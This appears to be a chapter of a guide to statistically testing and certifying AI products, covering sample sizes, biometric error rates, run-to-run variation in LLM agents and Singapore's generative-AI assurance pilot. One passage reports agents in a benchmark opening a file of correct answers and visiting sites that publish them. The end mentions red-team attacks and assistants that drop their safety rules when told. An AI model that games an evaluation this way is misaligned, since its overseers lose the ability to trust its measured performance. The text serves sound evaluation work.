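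With 188 correct out of 200, the observed accuracy is again 94%, but the p-value falls to 0.032 and the detector passes. Schweighofer and colleagues give the lower end of a 95% confidence interval as 88.5% for 100 parts and 90.4% for 200, so only the larger sample rules out a true accuracy of 90%. The detector passes because its accuracy is probably above 90%, but the test does not establish that it is 94%.

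The same calculation works for the share of scratches found, with *n* as the number of scratched parts in the sample.

### How often a good product passes

A product can fail a test even if it meets the requirement, because the laboratory may not have collected enough evidence to show it. This may well be what happened to the detector that got 94 out of 100. A test's *power* is the probability that it passes a product that meets the requirement. A laboratory can calculate power in advance for any true accuracy it considers plausible. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a paper on certifying systems that can decline to answer, recommends doing so during planning, using the exact binomial formula.

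With 200 parts, a detector must get at least 188 right to pass. A detector with a true accuracy of 94%, four percentage points above the requirement, has about a 58% chance of passing, so it would fail about 42% of the time.

| Parts tested | Correct answers needed | Chance of passing if true accuracy is 94% | Chance of passing if true accuracy is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 28% | 2.4% |
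| 200 | 188 | 58% | 3.2% |
| 400 | 371 | 87% | 3.6% |

A maker who thinks the detector is about 94% accurate should therefore pay for 400 parts or improve the detector first. The number of parts needed depends heavily on the margin over the requirement. To have an 80% chance of passing, a detector needs about 300 parts if its true accuracy is 94%, but about 5,400 if it is 91%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with control programs that learn by trial and error, likewise finds that the number of trials needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

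For the buyer, a pass is much more informative than a fail, since a detector with 90% accuracy or less has at most a 3.2% chance of passing a test on 200 parts. The share of certified detectors that are good enough also depends on which products makers submit, so it is not necessarily 97%. If 100 detectors with 94% accuracy and 100 with 90% take the test, about 58 of the better ones and three of the others will pass. If 1,000 of the weaker ones take it instead of 100, about 32 of them will pass, and more than a third of the certificates will be wrong.

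Buyers can judge a test result only if the laboratory tells them the number of samples, the sampling strategy, the requirement and the significance level. BSI Group's *AI Performance* (2025), a brochure for its testing service, offers a "Confirmation Letter" as evidence that BSI has tested a model against quantifiable metrics, but the brochure mentions no sample sizes or thresholds. A buyer who receives such a letter should check whether it includes them and, if not, ask for them.

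### Repeated attempts

Makers whose products fail will want to retest them. This is fair to a good product that failed by chance, but it also gives a bad product more chances to pass by luck. If a laboratory runs the 200-part test five times on a detector with 90% accuracy, using new parts each time, the detector has a 15% chance of passing at least once. A buyer who sees only the successful report would think that chance was 3%.

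Stopping early causes a similar problem. If a laboratory checks the result after every ten parts and stops as soon as the p-value is below 5%, the product gets many chances to pass, and the real probability of a false pass is well above 5%.

Laboratories can save work by stopping early if they use a test designed for it. In a *sequential* test, they add up the evidence after each trial and stop when it crosses a limit they set in advance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, calculates that such a test needs roughly 58 sessions to distinguish a success rate of 95% from one of 85%, against 184 for a fixed-size method. The figure of 184 comes from a very cautious general formula. A binomial test would need roughly 100 sessions, so the real saving is smaller. The paper also warns that neither method it compares remains valid if a team watches the results and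 stops when they look good, and it proposes another kind of certificate for that situation.

### Several requirements

Most products must meet more than one requirement. Suppose a detector has ten and falls just short of each. Each test at the 5% level then has about a 5% chance of passing it by mistake. If the tests are independent, the probability of no false passes is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance of at least one. Statisticians call this the *multiple comparison problem*.

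The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests, the laboratory runs each at 0.5%, and the probability of any false pass is then at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent. This reduces the power of each test. With 200 parts, a detector needs 191 correct answers to pass instead of 188, and one with a true accuracy of 94% passes a given test only 23% of the time. The laboratory can restore the power with a larger sample. According to *Available Guardrails*, the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, as long as the margin over the requirement stays the same.

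Schweighofer and colleagues want the significance level to cover all the requirements together, but whether a laboratory needs the correction depends on what it certifies. It doesn't need one if the product must pass all ten tests to get a certificate. Suppose the detector meets nine requirements but falls short on red parts. It can get the certificate only by passing the test on red parts by chance, which has a probability of at most 5%. If it falls short on several requirements, it must pass several tests by chance, so the probability of wrongly certifying it is still at most 5%. A correction would only make good products fail more often.

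The laboratory needs to correct for multiple tests if it reports each pass as a separate claim, for example "meets the requirement for blue parts" and "meets the requirement for night shifts", and wants to limit the chance that any of these claims is false. It also needs to do so if passing one of several tests is enough, as when a maker submits ten versions of a detector and sells whichever passes.

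Requiring a product to pass every test is hard on its maker. If a good product has an 87% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only about a 25% chance of passing them all. For a detector that is 94% accurate on every requirement, raising that chance to 90% takes nearly 700 samples per test.

Updates to a certified product raise the same issue, because each new version needs its own test, which brings another chance of a false pass. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest two ways to limit the total risk. In the first, *fixed sequence testing*, the laboratory tests every version at the full 5%, but the first failure ends the series and no later version can pass. This is simple, but a maker that repairs a product after a failed test cannot get the new version certified.

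The *fallback procedure* avoids that by dividing the 5% among the versions in advance. If a maker plans five versions and gives 1% to each, the laboratory tests version 1 at 1%. If version 1 passes, its 1% carries over, so the laboratory tests version 2 at 2%. If version 2 also passes, the laboratory tests version 3 at 3%. If version 3 fails, the 3% is lost and the laboratory tests version 4 at 1%. The maker can continue after a failure, but needs stronger evidence for the next pass.

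### Wrong and disputed labels

All these calculations assume that the laboratory knows which parts have scratches. Suppose that 2% of its labels are wrong, and that these errors are independent of the detector's. A detector that is really 94% accurate will then appear to be 92.2% accurate, because every correct answer it gives on a mislabelled part counts as a mistake. Its chance of passing the 200-part test falls from 58% to about 22%.

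Wrong labels can also raise a product's score. If the inspector who labelled the training photographs overlooks faint scratches, the detector may learn to overlook them too. If the same inspector then labels the test photographs, the detector's mistakes will match those in the labels, and its score will be too high. The laboratory should at least use different inspectors for the test photographs, and preferably a better method, such as examining the part itself under a magnifying glass.

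Other labels are disputable because the definition is vague, as with faint marks. The laboratory can have two inspectors label every part independently and ask a third person to settle any disagreements, without showing any of them the detector's answer. It can also report the result with and without the disputed parts to show how much they affect it.

Doubtful cases are best dealt with before anyone sees the results, because removing even a few afterwards can turn a fail into a pass. For example, a detector that gets 186 out of 200 answers right fails, with a p-value of 0.093. If someone then removes two of the 14 mistakes after judging the photographs unclear, the score becomes 186 out of 198, the p-value falls to 0.035, and the detector passes.

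ISO/IEC 19795-1 (ISO, 2021), the international standard for testing biometric products such as face and fingerprint recognition, warns that data collection mistakes can easily cause more errors than the product itself, for example when a test subject uses the wrong finger or types the wrong number. Under the standard, testers may discard samples only by criteria fixed in advance, such as excluding fingerprints with a captured area of less than 0.25 square centimetres, and they must report how many they discarded. If testers correct labels afterwards, they should not rely solely on the output of the product they are testing.

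### Who decides that a sample is representative

Schweighofer and colleagues call a sample representative if it is drawn independently and at random according to the definition of the application domain. Because that definition is written in words, people will interpret it differently. Engineers might disagree, for example, about whether "normal factory lighting" includes a winter morning with the doors open.

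Schweighofer and colleagues base their solution on product liability cases, in which courts ask what an average consumer would expect from a label or an advertisement. The auditors ask how an "average informed user" would understand the definition, and treat the combined understanding of such users as the true application domain.

This is a reasonable standard for settling disputes, but it does not specify whom a laboratory should ask, or how many people. The auditor will often have to guess what informed users would think. A laboratory could check this guess by giving the definition to several engineers who know the industry but not the product and having each draw up a sampling plan. If their plans differ a lot, the definition needs more detail. Schweighofer and colleagues do not report an experiment of this kind.

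The catalogue in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) offers a more mechanical check. Where possible, the maker measures how well the data cover the application domain, for instance by dividing the domain into a grid and checking whether each cell contains any data. For the scratch detector, the cells might be combinations of colour, size and site. If there are no large red parts from one of the sites, the gap will be obvious without any debate about average users. This check cannot replace random sampling, because a sample can fill every cell and still contain far too many red parts. It also misses gaps in anything the grid leaves out. If the grid doesn't include lighting, an auditor won't notice that every photograph was taken on a summer afternoon.

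### False matches and false non-matches

Biometric testing has well-developed rules for these measurements. The current standard is the 2021 edition of ISO/IEC 19795-1. ISO has marked it for revision, and a draft successor is available.

The laboratory runs *mated* trials, which compare two samples from the same person, such as a passport photograph and a new picture, and *non-mated* trials, which compare samples from different people. The *false non-match rate* is the share of mated trials in which the product fails to match the samples, and the *false match rate* is the share of non-mated trials in which it matches them.

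The two rates depend on each other. A face recognition product usually scores how similar two pictures are and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 mated and 100,000 non-mated trials. At a low threshold, the product misses 10 mated pairs and wrongly matches 100 non-mated ones, giving rates of 1% and 0.1%. At a higher threshold, it misses 30 and wrongly matches 10, giving 3% and 0.01%. A maker can make either rate look good by choosing a threshold that worsens the other, so a laboratory has to report both at the same threshold.

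The number of people matters more than the number of trials. ISO says that ten pairs of samples from each of 100 people do not provide the same certainty as one pair from each of 1,000 people. If a product has trouble with someone's face, it will probably fail that person repeatedly. But asking a volunteer for another picture costs much less than finding a new volunteer, so taking several pictures each of fewer people often gives a more precise result for the same money. Under the Rule of 30, a common guide to test size, a tester who has seen 30 errors can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. For an error rate of about 1%, that takes 3,000 trials. ISO warns that such rules overstate the certainty of biometric results because they ignore the differences between people.

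The FIDO Alliance, an industry association for sign-in technology, uses these principles in a certification programme with accredited laboratories. iBeta, which has tested biometric products since 2012, is one of the companies that offer the tests. The alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024) counts errors per transaction, which can include several attempts. If the product rejects someone on the first attempt but accepts them on the second, the transaction therefore does not count as a false rejection.

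For products that compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity document, the lower certification level requires 25 test subjects and a false accept rate below 1 in 100. The higher level requires 100 subjects and a rate below 1 in 3,000. The upper bound of an 80% confidence interval, not just the measured rate, must be below the limit. This is a weaker requirement than TÜV AUSTRIA's 5% test, because a product whose true rate is exactly at the limit could pass by chance up to 10% of the time if the interval is two-sided, or 20% if it is one-sided.

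The number of subjects also restricts how strict the limit can be. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs. If the product makes no false match in 4,950 independent trials, the one-sided 80% upper bound is about 1 in 3,075, which only just meets the requirement. Because each person appears in 99 pairs, the pairs are not independent, and the actual uncertainty is larger. The problem of statistical power arises here again, and the programme leaves makers to solve it. The FIDO Alliance expects them to aim for rates much better than the limits, so that random variation does not make their products fail.

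The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms on much larger collections of stored images. ROC (2025), an American maker of such algorithms, cites false non-match rates that NIST measured at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000. One set of trials compares visa application photographs with pictures taken at the border, and another compares border pictures with earlier ones. These trials test only the algorithm, so they do not measure how often a camera at an airport gate takes a picture too dark to use.

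NIST updated its one-to-one results in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, ROC's new algorithm had the fourth-lowest false non-match rate for pairs of police photographs and the fifth-lowest for pairs of border pictures. Its worst placing was 14th, in a category with faces turned at least 45 degrees from the camera. These placings show that an algorithm's relative performance depends on the kind of photograph. They don't show how many travellers it would fail to recognise, which could be far too many even for the best algorithm or acceptably few for the one in 14th place. To find out, a border agency needs the false non-match rate on photographs like its own, at the threshold it intends to use.

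## Testing products whose answers vary from run to run

Some AI products can give different outputs for the same input on different runs, which engineers call *non-determinism*. A run is one execution of one task. A chatbot may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, and an agent that books flights may succeed and then fail although nobody has changed it. A face recognition algorithm, by contrast, will normally give the same score each time it compares the same two image files.

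Much of this variation is harmless, since differently worded answers can all be correct. A laboratory therefore usually marks each run as pass or fail and looks at how often the result changes.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program around it picks one at random using those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how often less probable tokens are picked. Makers usually keep some randomness because it makes the text more varied and, for some tasks, the answers more accurate. At temperature zero the program always picks the most probable token, so the output should be the same every time.

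In practice, the answer often varies from run to run because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run language models. The smallest BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078. If a chip adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then adds 1, the sum is 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each sum rounds back down to 1. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference like this can decide which one the program picks.

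The order changes between identical requests because providers process several customers' requests together in a *batch*. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that the main cause of non-determinism is that the batch size changes with the load on the server. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how batching affects token probabilities. They ran exam questions 50 times in batches with other questions, using four models and four types of chip. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed, but those in between varied noticeably, and more so in larger batches. The results were similar across models and chips.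 Batching therefore matters mainly where more than one token is likely, and a long answer has more such places than a short one.

The effect on a test score can be large. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in BF16, a 16-bit number format, and zero in a 32-bit format. Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, so an early difference can grow. However, 9 points on AIME'24 is only about three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

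Agents have further sources of variation because they use tools. A website may change, a service may limit requests, or a search may return an error. The test program's time limits and retry rules add more variation. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025), for example, any question that took longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong, so a slow connection could turn a pass into a fail. Model updates are another source of variation. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI warns customers that identical requests can give slightly different outputs over time, and supplies an identifier that helps them track such changes.

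### Why one run per task misleads

The largest study of this problem is *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). It tested three models on SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of 500 real programming problems with automatic tests for the solutions. Each model was tested with two *scaffolds*, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and at two temperature settings, one of them zero. The study ran each combination ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 runs.

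Within each of the 12 configurations, the best of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points above the worst. A maker that ran the test once could have reported any of the ten. Even at temperature zero, one model scored between 19.8% and 25.2% on the same problems with the same settings.

For example, an agent run twice at temperature zero had to add a method to part of the web framework Django. Its first 93 tokens were identical in both runs, but then it decided to "search for" the relevant class in one run and to "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked only in the file where it expected the class to be, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

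A laboratory therefore cannot tell from one run of each task whether version 2 of an agent is better than version 1 if their scores differ by only 2 or 3 points. With the variation typical in the study, it would need to run the whole collection of tasks nine times on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 2 points, and 36 times for a difference of 1 point. A single run on each version would be enough to detect a difference of 10 points.

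### pass@k and pass^k

The average score also doesn't show whether an agent that solved a task today will solve it again tomorrow. Two other measures deal with this. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs of the same task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. pass@k is useful when somebody can check the results and keep a good one, as a programmer can with code. If the product acts by itself and every failure reaches a customer, pass^k is the more useful measure for the buyer.

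If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p* and the runs are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k is *p*^*k*. The laboratory doesn't know *p*, only how often the agent succeeded in its test runs. Using that observed success rate for *p* gives estimates of pass^3 that are too high on average. For example, if the agent succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51.

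Suppose *p* is 0.5, so pass^2 is 0.25, and the laboratory uses the simple method, squaring the success rate from two runs. A quarter of the time both runs succeed, and the estimate is 1. Half of the time one succeeds, and the estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The rest of the time both fail, and the estimate is 0. The average estimate is 0.375, which is higher than the true value of 0.25. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the simple method in effect draws runs with replacement, so it can count the same success twice.

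The unbiased estimate uses each run at most once. With *c* successes in *n* runs, it is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

which is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. For 8 successes in 10 runs and *k* = 3, that is 56/120, or 0.47. The corresponding estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). Here it is 1, because only two runs failed and any group of three must include a success.

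The laboratory has to calculate these figures for each task and then average them, because agents with the same average score can behave very differently. For example, agent A might succeed with probability 0.9 on every task, while agent B always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | almost 1 | 0.90 |
| pass^8 | 0.43 | 0.90 |

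Agent B is easier to manage if the buyer can find out which tasks it fails and give those to people. Agent A can fail at any task, but if a check reliably detects its failures, retrying will nearly always fix them.

pass^8 refers to eight runs of the *same* task, such as a report that the agent prepares every month or a question that many customers ask. If a buyer gives the agent eight different tasks, chosen at random, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.43 for both agents. The laboratory should therefore choose *k* according to how often the same task will recur in use.

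Real agents fall between A and B. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model DeepSWE solved an average of 34.4% of the problems per run with one scaffold. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. Devstral-2, a stronger model, averaged 63.5%, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

An estimate of pass^k for a single task is very imprecise. Ten successes in ten runs give an estimated pass^8 of 1, but an agent with a 75% chance of success on each run will succeed ten times out of ten about 6% of the time, and its true pass^8 is 0.10. The average over a hundred tasks is much more precise than the estimate for any single task.

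### Adding tasks or adding runs

A laboratory with a limited budget has to decide whether to test more tasks or run the same tasks more often. Suppose it draws *n* tasks at random from the application domain and runs each *r* times. The average score is uncertain because scores vary both between tasks and between runs of the same task.

One is luck within each task. If the agent's success probability on a task is *p*, the success rate over *r* runs has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*r*. Let σ²(within) be the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the tasks in the domain. The other cause is that some tasks are harder than others, so the score depends on which tasks the laboratory happened to draw. Let σ²(between) be the variance of *p* from task to task. The success rate on one randomly drawn task then has a variance of σ²(between) + σ²(within)/*r*, and averaging over *n* independent tasks divides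 this by *n*:

variance of the average score = σ²(between)/*n* + σ²(within)/(*nr*).

More tasks reduce both terms, while more runs reduce only the second. Take an agent with an average score of 80%, a σ²(between) of 0.09 and a σ²(within) of 0.07. The standard error is the square root of the variance:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.040 |
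| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.031 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.028 |

Running 200 tasks once each gives a more precise result than running 100 tasks ten times each, and it takes a fifth as many runs. Even an unlimited number of runs on 100 tasks would leave a standard error of 0.030.

If new tasks cost nothing, the laboratory should therefore run each task once and use as many tasks as it can. But somebody has to write every new task and check its solution. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the best number of runs per task for a given budget:

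*r* = √( σ²(within) × cost of a task / (σ²(between) × cost of a run) ).

If a new task costs €100 and a run costs €4, about four runs per task give the most precise estimate for the agent in the table. With €10,000, the laboratory could afford 96 tasks with one run each (standard error 0.041), 86 tasks with four runs each (0.035) or 71 tasks with ten runs each (0.037). The standard error changes little as long as the number of runs is roughly right.

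Repeated runs are also useful when there are no more tasks to add, or when the buyer wants to know pass^k. They are even more useful when the buyer cares about exactly these tasks, for example 100 standard transactions that make up the whole job. The first term then disappears, because it no longer matters that another draw could have produced harder tasks. In that case, the standard error for the agent above is 0.026 with one run per task and 0.008 with ten.

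A common mistake is to treat ten runs of each of 100 tasks as 1,000 independent results. In the example, this gives a standard error of 0.013 instead of 0.031. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, it gave 0.025 instead of 0.073. One of the formulas that Mustahsan and colleagues recommend has the same fault. Applied to GPT-4o's results on the easiest questions in their study, it would give a margin of error of ±1.4 points. The margin in their own results table, which accounts for differences between questions, is ±8.7 points.

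### How much repetition helped in practice

Zhou and colleagues measured both kinds of variance for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the instructions and five runs of each problem. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by at most 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that gained most. On about 80% of the problems, the models either passed all five runs or failed all five, so there was little random variation to average out. With correctly calculated intervals, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking.

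These limits apply to one set of problems at a temperature of 0.3, with each model writing its program in a single step. Agents that work through many steps seem to vary more. DeepSWE averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which implies that σ²(within) and σ²(between) were about equal. In that case, repeating runs could narrow the interval by at most 29%. A laboratory can run a small pilot to find out what applies to the product it is testing, and Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs per task.

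Testing two versions of a product on the same tasks measures the difference between them more precisely, since a hard task is then hard for both. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after additional training on simulated office work. On 104 banking support tasks, its average rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. The standard error of each score was at least 3 points, but that of the improvement was only 1.2 points. The task-by-task comparison also showed that the success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. A bank would want to know this before installing the update, though some of these declines will have been due to chance.

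Across all five kinds of office work in the comparison, pass^k rose but pass@20 hardly changed. The training mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

### The intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation* combines the two variances into a single number, σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within)). It is 1 if each task gives the same result on every run, and 0 if all tasks have the same success probability and their results differ only by chance. For the agent in the table above, it is 0.09/0.16, or 0.56.

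Mustahsan and colleagues measured the intraclass correlation by running each question 64 times. They used GAIA, whose questions require web searches and several steps of reasoning, and 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a system can combine facts from several documents. The values ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest was for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, where it answered 6.6% correctly. GPT-5 answered 44.2% of the same questions correctly and had an intraclass correlation of 0.63.

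The paper concludes that GPT-5 was much more consistent as well as more accurate than GPT-4o, and that an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if the intraclass correlation also rises. Its figures don't support this. They imply a σ²(within) of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's results on a given question varied *more* from run to run. Its intraclass correlation was higher because the differences between questions had grown even more. GPT-4o's results varied less from run to run because it failed nearly every question nearly every time.

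The rule can also reject a real improvement. Agent B, which always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the rest, has an intraclass correlation of 1. An agent that succeeds with probability 0.99 on every task has an intraclass correlation of 0, even though its average score and pass^8 (0.92) are both better. The intraclass correlation is useful for planning a test because it shows how much repeating runs can help, but σ²(within) and pass^k are much easier to interpret as measures of reliability.

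Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 runs to estimate the intraclass correlation, or at least 32 for complex tasks, because their estimates kept falling as they added runs. On the easiest GAIA questions, the estimate for GPT-4o fell from 0.65 with two runs to 0.56 with 64. Most of this fall comes from their formula, which counts some of the run-to-run variation within each question as a difference between questions. With the variances they report, the formula should give about 0.64 for two runs. Zhou and colleagues subtract this variation, so two or three runs were enough for a rough estimate.

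### Capability and consistency

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether the problem disappears as models improve. They used 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, using the 165 questions of GAIA and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. They set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting.

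Accuracy rose steeply over the two years, but the overall reliability score improved only a little. The reliability score rose moderately in customer service and hardly at all on GAIA. It combines how consistent an agent is, how well it copes with changed conditions, and how well it detects whether it has succeeded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

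Part of this result follows from how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. For each task they calculate (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. This is 1 if all the runs end the same way and 0 if half of them succeed. They chose this measure to be independent of accuracy, so an agent that always fails scores 1. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which lists the team's results, the least accurate agent solves 16.7% of its tasks and has a consistency of 0.80, compared with 0.87 for an agent that solves 79.0%.

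An agent whose chance of success on every task rose from 10% to 90% would have the same consistency, 0.64, but its pass^8 would rise from practically zero to 0.43. Most buyers would call that agent more reliable, so the study doesn't show that new agents fail as often as old ones did. However, even the more accurate models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on many of the same tasks, so a laboratory still needs to repeat runs when a product contains a recent model.

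### What to fix, log and report

Before the test, the laboratory should fix the model version, instructions, tools, temperature and marking rules. It should also fix the number of runs, since a laboratory that repeats only the failed tasks will raise the score. An agent that changes a database needs the same starting data for every run, or earlier runs will affect later ones.

The laboratory should also decide in advance how to handle time limits and retries. If the product itself retries after an error, the laboratory should leave that feature on and count the final result, because retrying is part of what the customer buys. If the laboratory's own internet connection fails, it should repeat the run under a rule written beforehand, because the result doesn't reflect how the product performs.

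The laboratory should spread runs over different days and times, because load and batch size change. If it sends all ten at once, the same temporary fault may affect them all. The provider may also store an answer and return it again, so that the ten runs count as only one.

The laboratory should keep the *trajectory* of every run, which is the full sequence of the agent's reasoning, its use of tools and what the tools returned. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that many failures are visible only in the trajectory. Without it, the laboratory may be unable to tell whether a run failed because of a defect, chance or a broken website. The laboratory should also record the time, the settings and any version identifier from the provider.

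Trajectories can also expose false successes and failures caused by the test program, neither of which would show in a table of passes and fails. When the Princeton team checked its test program, it found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers to the GAIA questions, and that many agents had gone straight to websites that publish those answers. Agents had also failed every task that involved a certain type of spreadsheet, because the test program lacked a component for reading it.

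The report should give the number of tasks and runs per task, and state whether the margin of error applies only to these tasks or to the whole application domain. Besides the average, it should include pass^k for a *k* that suits the intended use, and list the tasks that the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. A buyer can then see whether the agent is unreliable at changing an address or at transferring money.

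### Freezing the randomness

A laboratory can remove much of the variation by setting the temperature to zero, fixing the *seed* (the starting number for the random draws) and using software that always calculates in the same order. This makes its results easier to reproduce, but they may no longer describe the product that customers use. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero, with the same scaffold. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% at its recommended temperature and 63.8% at zero, a difference easily explained by chance. A laboratory can't know whether setting the temperature to zero changes a product's score until it has tested both settings.

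Freezing also hides rare failures. Suppose a bank's assistant gives dangerously wrong advice in 1% of its answers to a certain question. At temperature zero it will probably give the usual, correct answer every time, so the laboratory will miss the wrong one. With the normal settings, 300 runs have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. Joshi and colleagues make this argument and conclude that tests should aim for stable frequencies of good and bad outcomes instead of identical text.

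They accept that identical output is very valuable for finding faults, for checking that an update has not broken anything, and for some audits. If an agent has deleted the wrong file, an engineer who can replay the run exactly is much more likely to find out why. Thinking Machines Lab goes further and treats non-determinism as a fault that providers should repair. This is technically possible but makes the models slower.

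The laboratory should run the main test with the product's settings as sold. If the maker ships the product with randomness switched off and controls the hardware, a frozen test is right, and the laboratory can spend its whole budget on additional tasks. If randomness is on, the laboratory should leave it on to measure performance and freeze it only afterwards, to investigate the failures it found.

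## Trials of chatbots and other generative applications

Generative applications use a language model to write text, and many different answers can be acceptable. A laboratory therefore needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones before it can mark a run as pass or fail. A new application has no record of customers' questions, so the laboratory usually has to write the test questions too.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

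Much of the public information about such trials comes from Singapore. In February 2025 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, started the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired 17 organisations that used or sold generative applications with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the organisations first chose the risks that mattered most to them. The testers then needed a metric for each risk, questions to put to the application, and a way to grade the answers.

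An outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the model inside it, and reviews of a company's processes did not count. According to the AI Verify Foundation, 16 of the 17 applications were live, seven of them only as trial versions or for selected users. Twelve were for staff and five for the public. Most of the 17 summarised documents, answered questions from a company's own documents or extracted data. Three used a language model to direct an agent.

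The organisations worried most about inaccurate answers, followed by breaches of industry rules and harmful content. Standard Chartered, for example, wanted to know whether its program for writing emails to wealthy clients followed the rules on investment advice. A company that makes software for screening job candidates chose unfair bias as the risk to test. Some risks that the organisations considered important went untested because time was short.

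The organisers did not ask to see the test results, and their report describes methods and difficulties but not how often the applications failed. The participants also volunteered, and some chose their own testers. The pilot is therefore good evidence of how testing firms work, but it reveals almost nothing about how reliable generative applications are.

OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes a permanent successor, which opened on 7 July 2025 and also accepts agents. Galvez (2026) reports in *Singapore AI sandbox highlights shift toward deployment-level governance* that the sandbox's projects include applications for healthcare, minors and recruitment.

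### Where the questions come from

Testers in the pilot used simulated users or situations in ten trials, test sets made for the application in nine, attacks in seven and public benchmarks in five. Some trials combined several of these methods.

A public benchmark is a fixed set of questions with answers or marking rules. The testers used benchmarks for faults that look much the same everywhere, such as toxic language or insecure code. Public benchmarks don't cover facts specific to one company, such as the number of days' leave in its staff handbook. What counts as offensive also varies from place to place. The testing firm AIDX wrote its own prompts for a Malaysian customer service chatbot because the deployer was worried about offending local religious, cultural and racial sensitivities.

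Changi General Hospital had old medical records that its tester, Softserve, could use once somebody had annotated them again. Another firm, Verify AI, had a language model write questions from the document behind a road safety chatbot. This method is quick and cheap, but it produces few questions about things the document doesn't cover, which real users also ask about.

To test Changi Airport's chatbot, Guardrails AI worked with airport staff to define different kinds of travellers, then used a language model to generate large numbers of questions that such people might ask. Guardrails AI used this simulation to look for invented facts, toxic replies and refusals to answer questions that the chatbot should have answered. PRISM Eval attacked the same chatbot separately.

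Thirteen of the 17 participants had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Most testers ended up with a few hundred test cases, and many trials took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

### The Starter Kit

IMDA used the lessons of the pilot, along with comments from more than 60 companies, to write a voluntary guide for testers. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) covers five risks, shown here with invented examples from a bank's assistant:

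| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | It quotes a fee that the bank does not charge |
| Bias in decision making | It recommends smaller loans to women than to men with the same finances |
| Undesirable content | It insults a customer's religion |
| Data leakage | It reveals another customer's balance |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | It drops its safety rules when a user tells it to |

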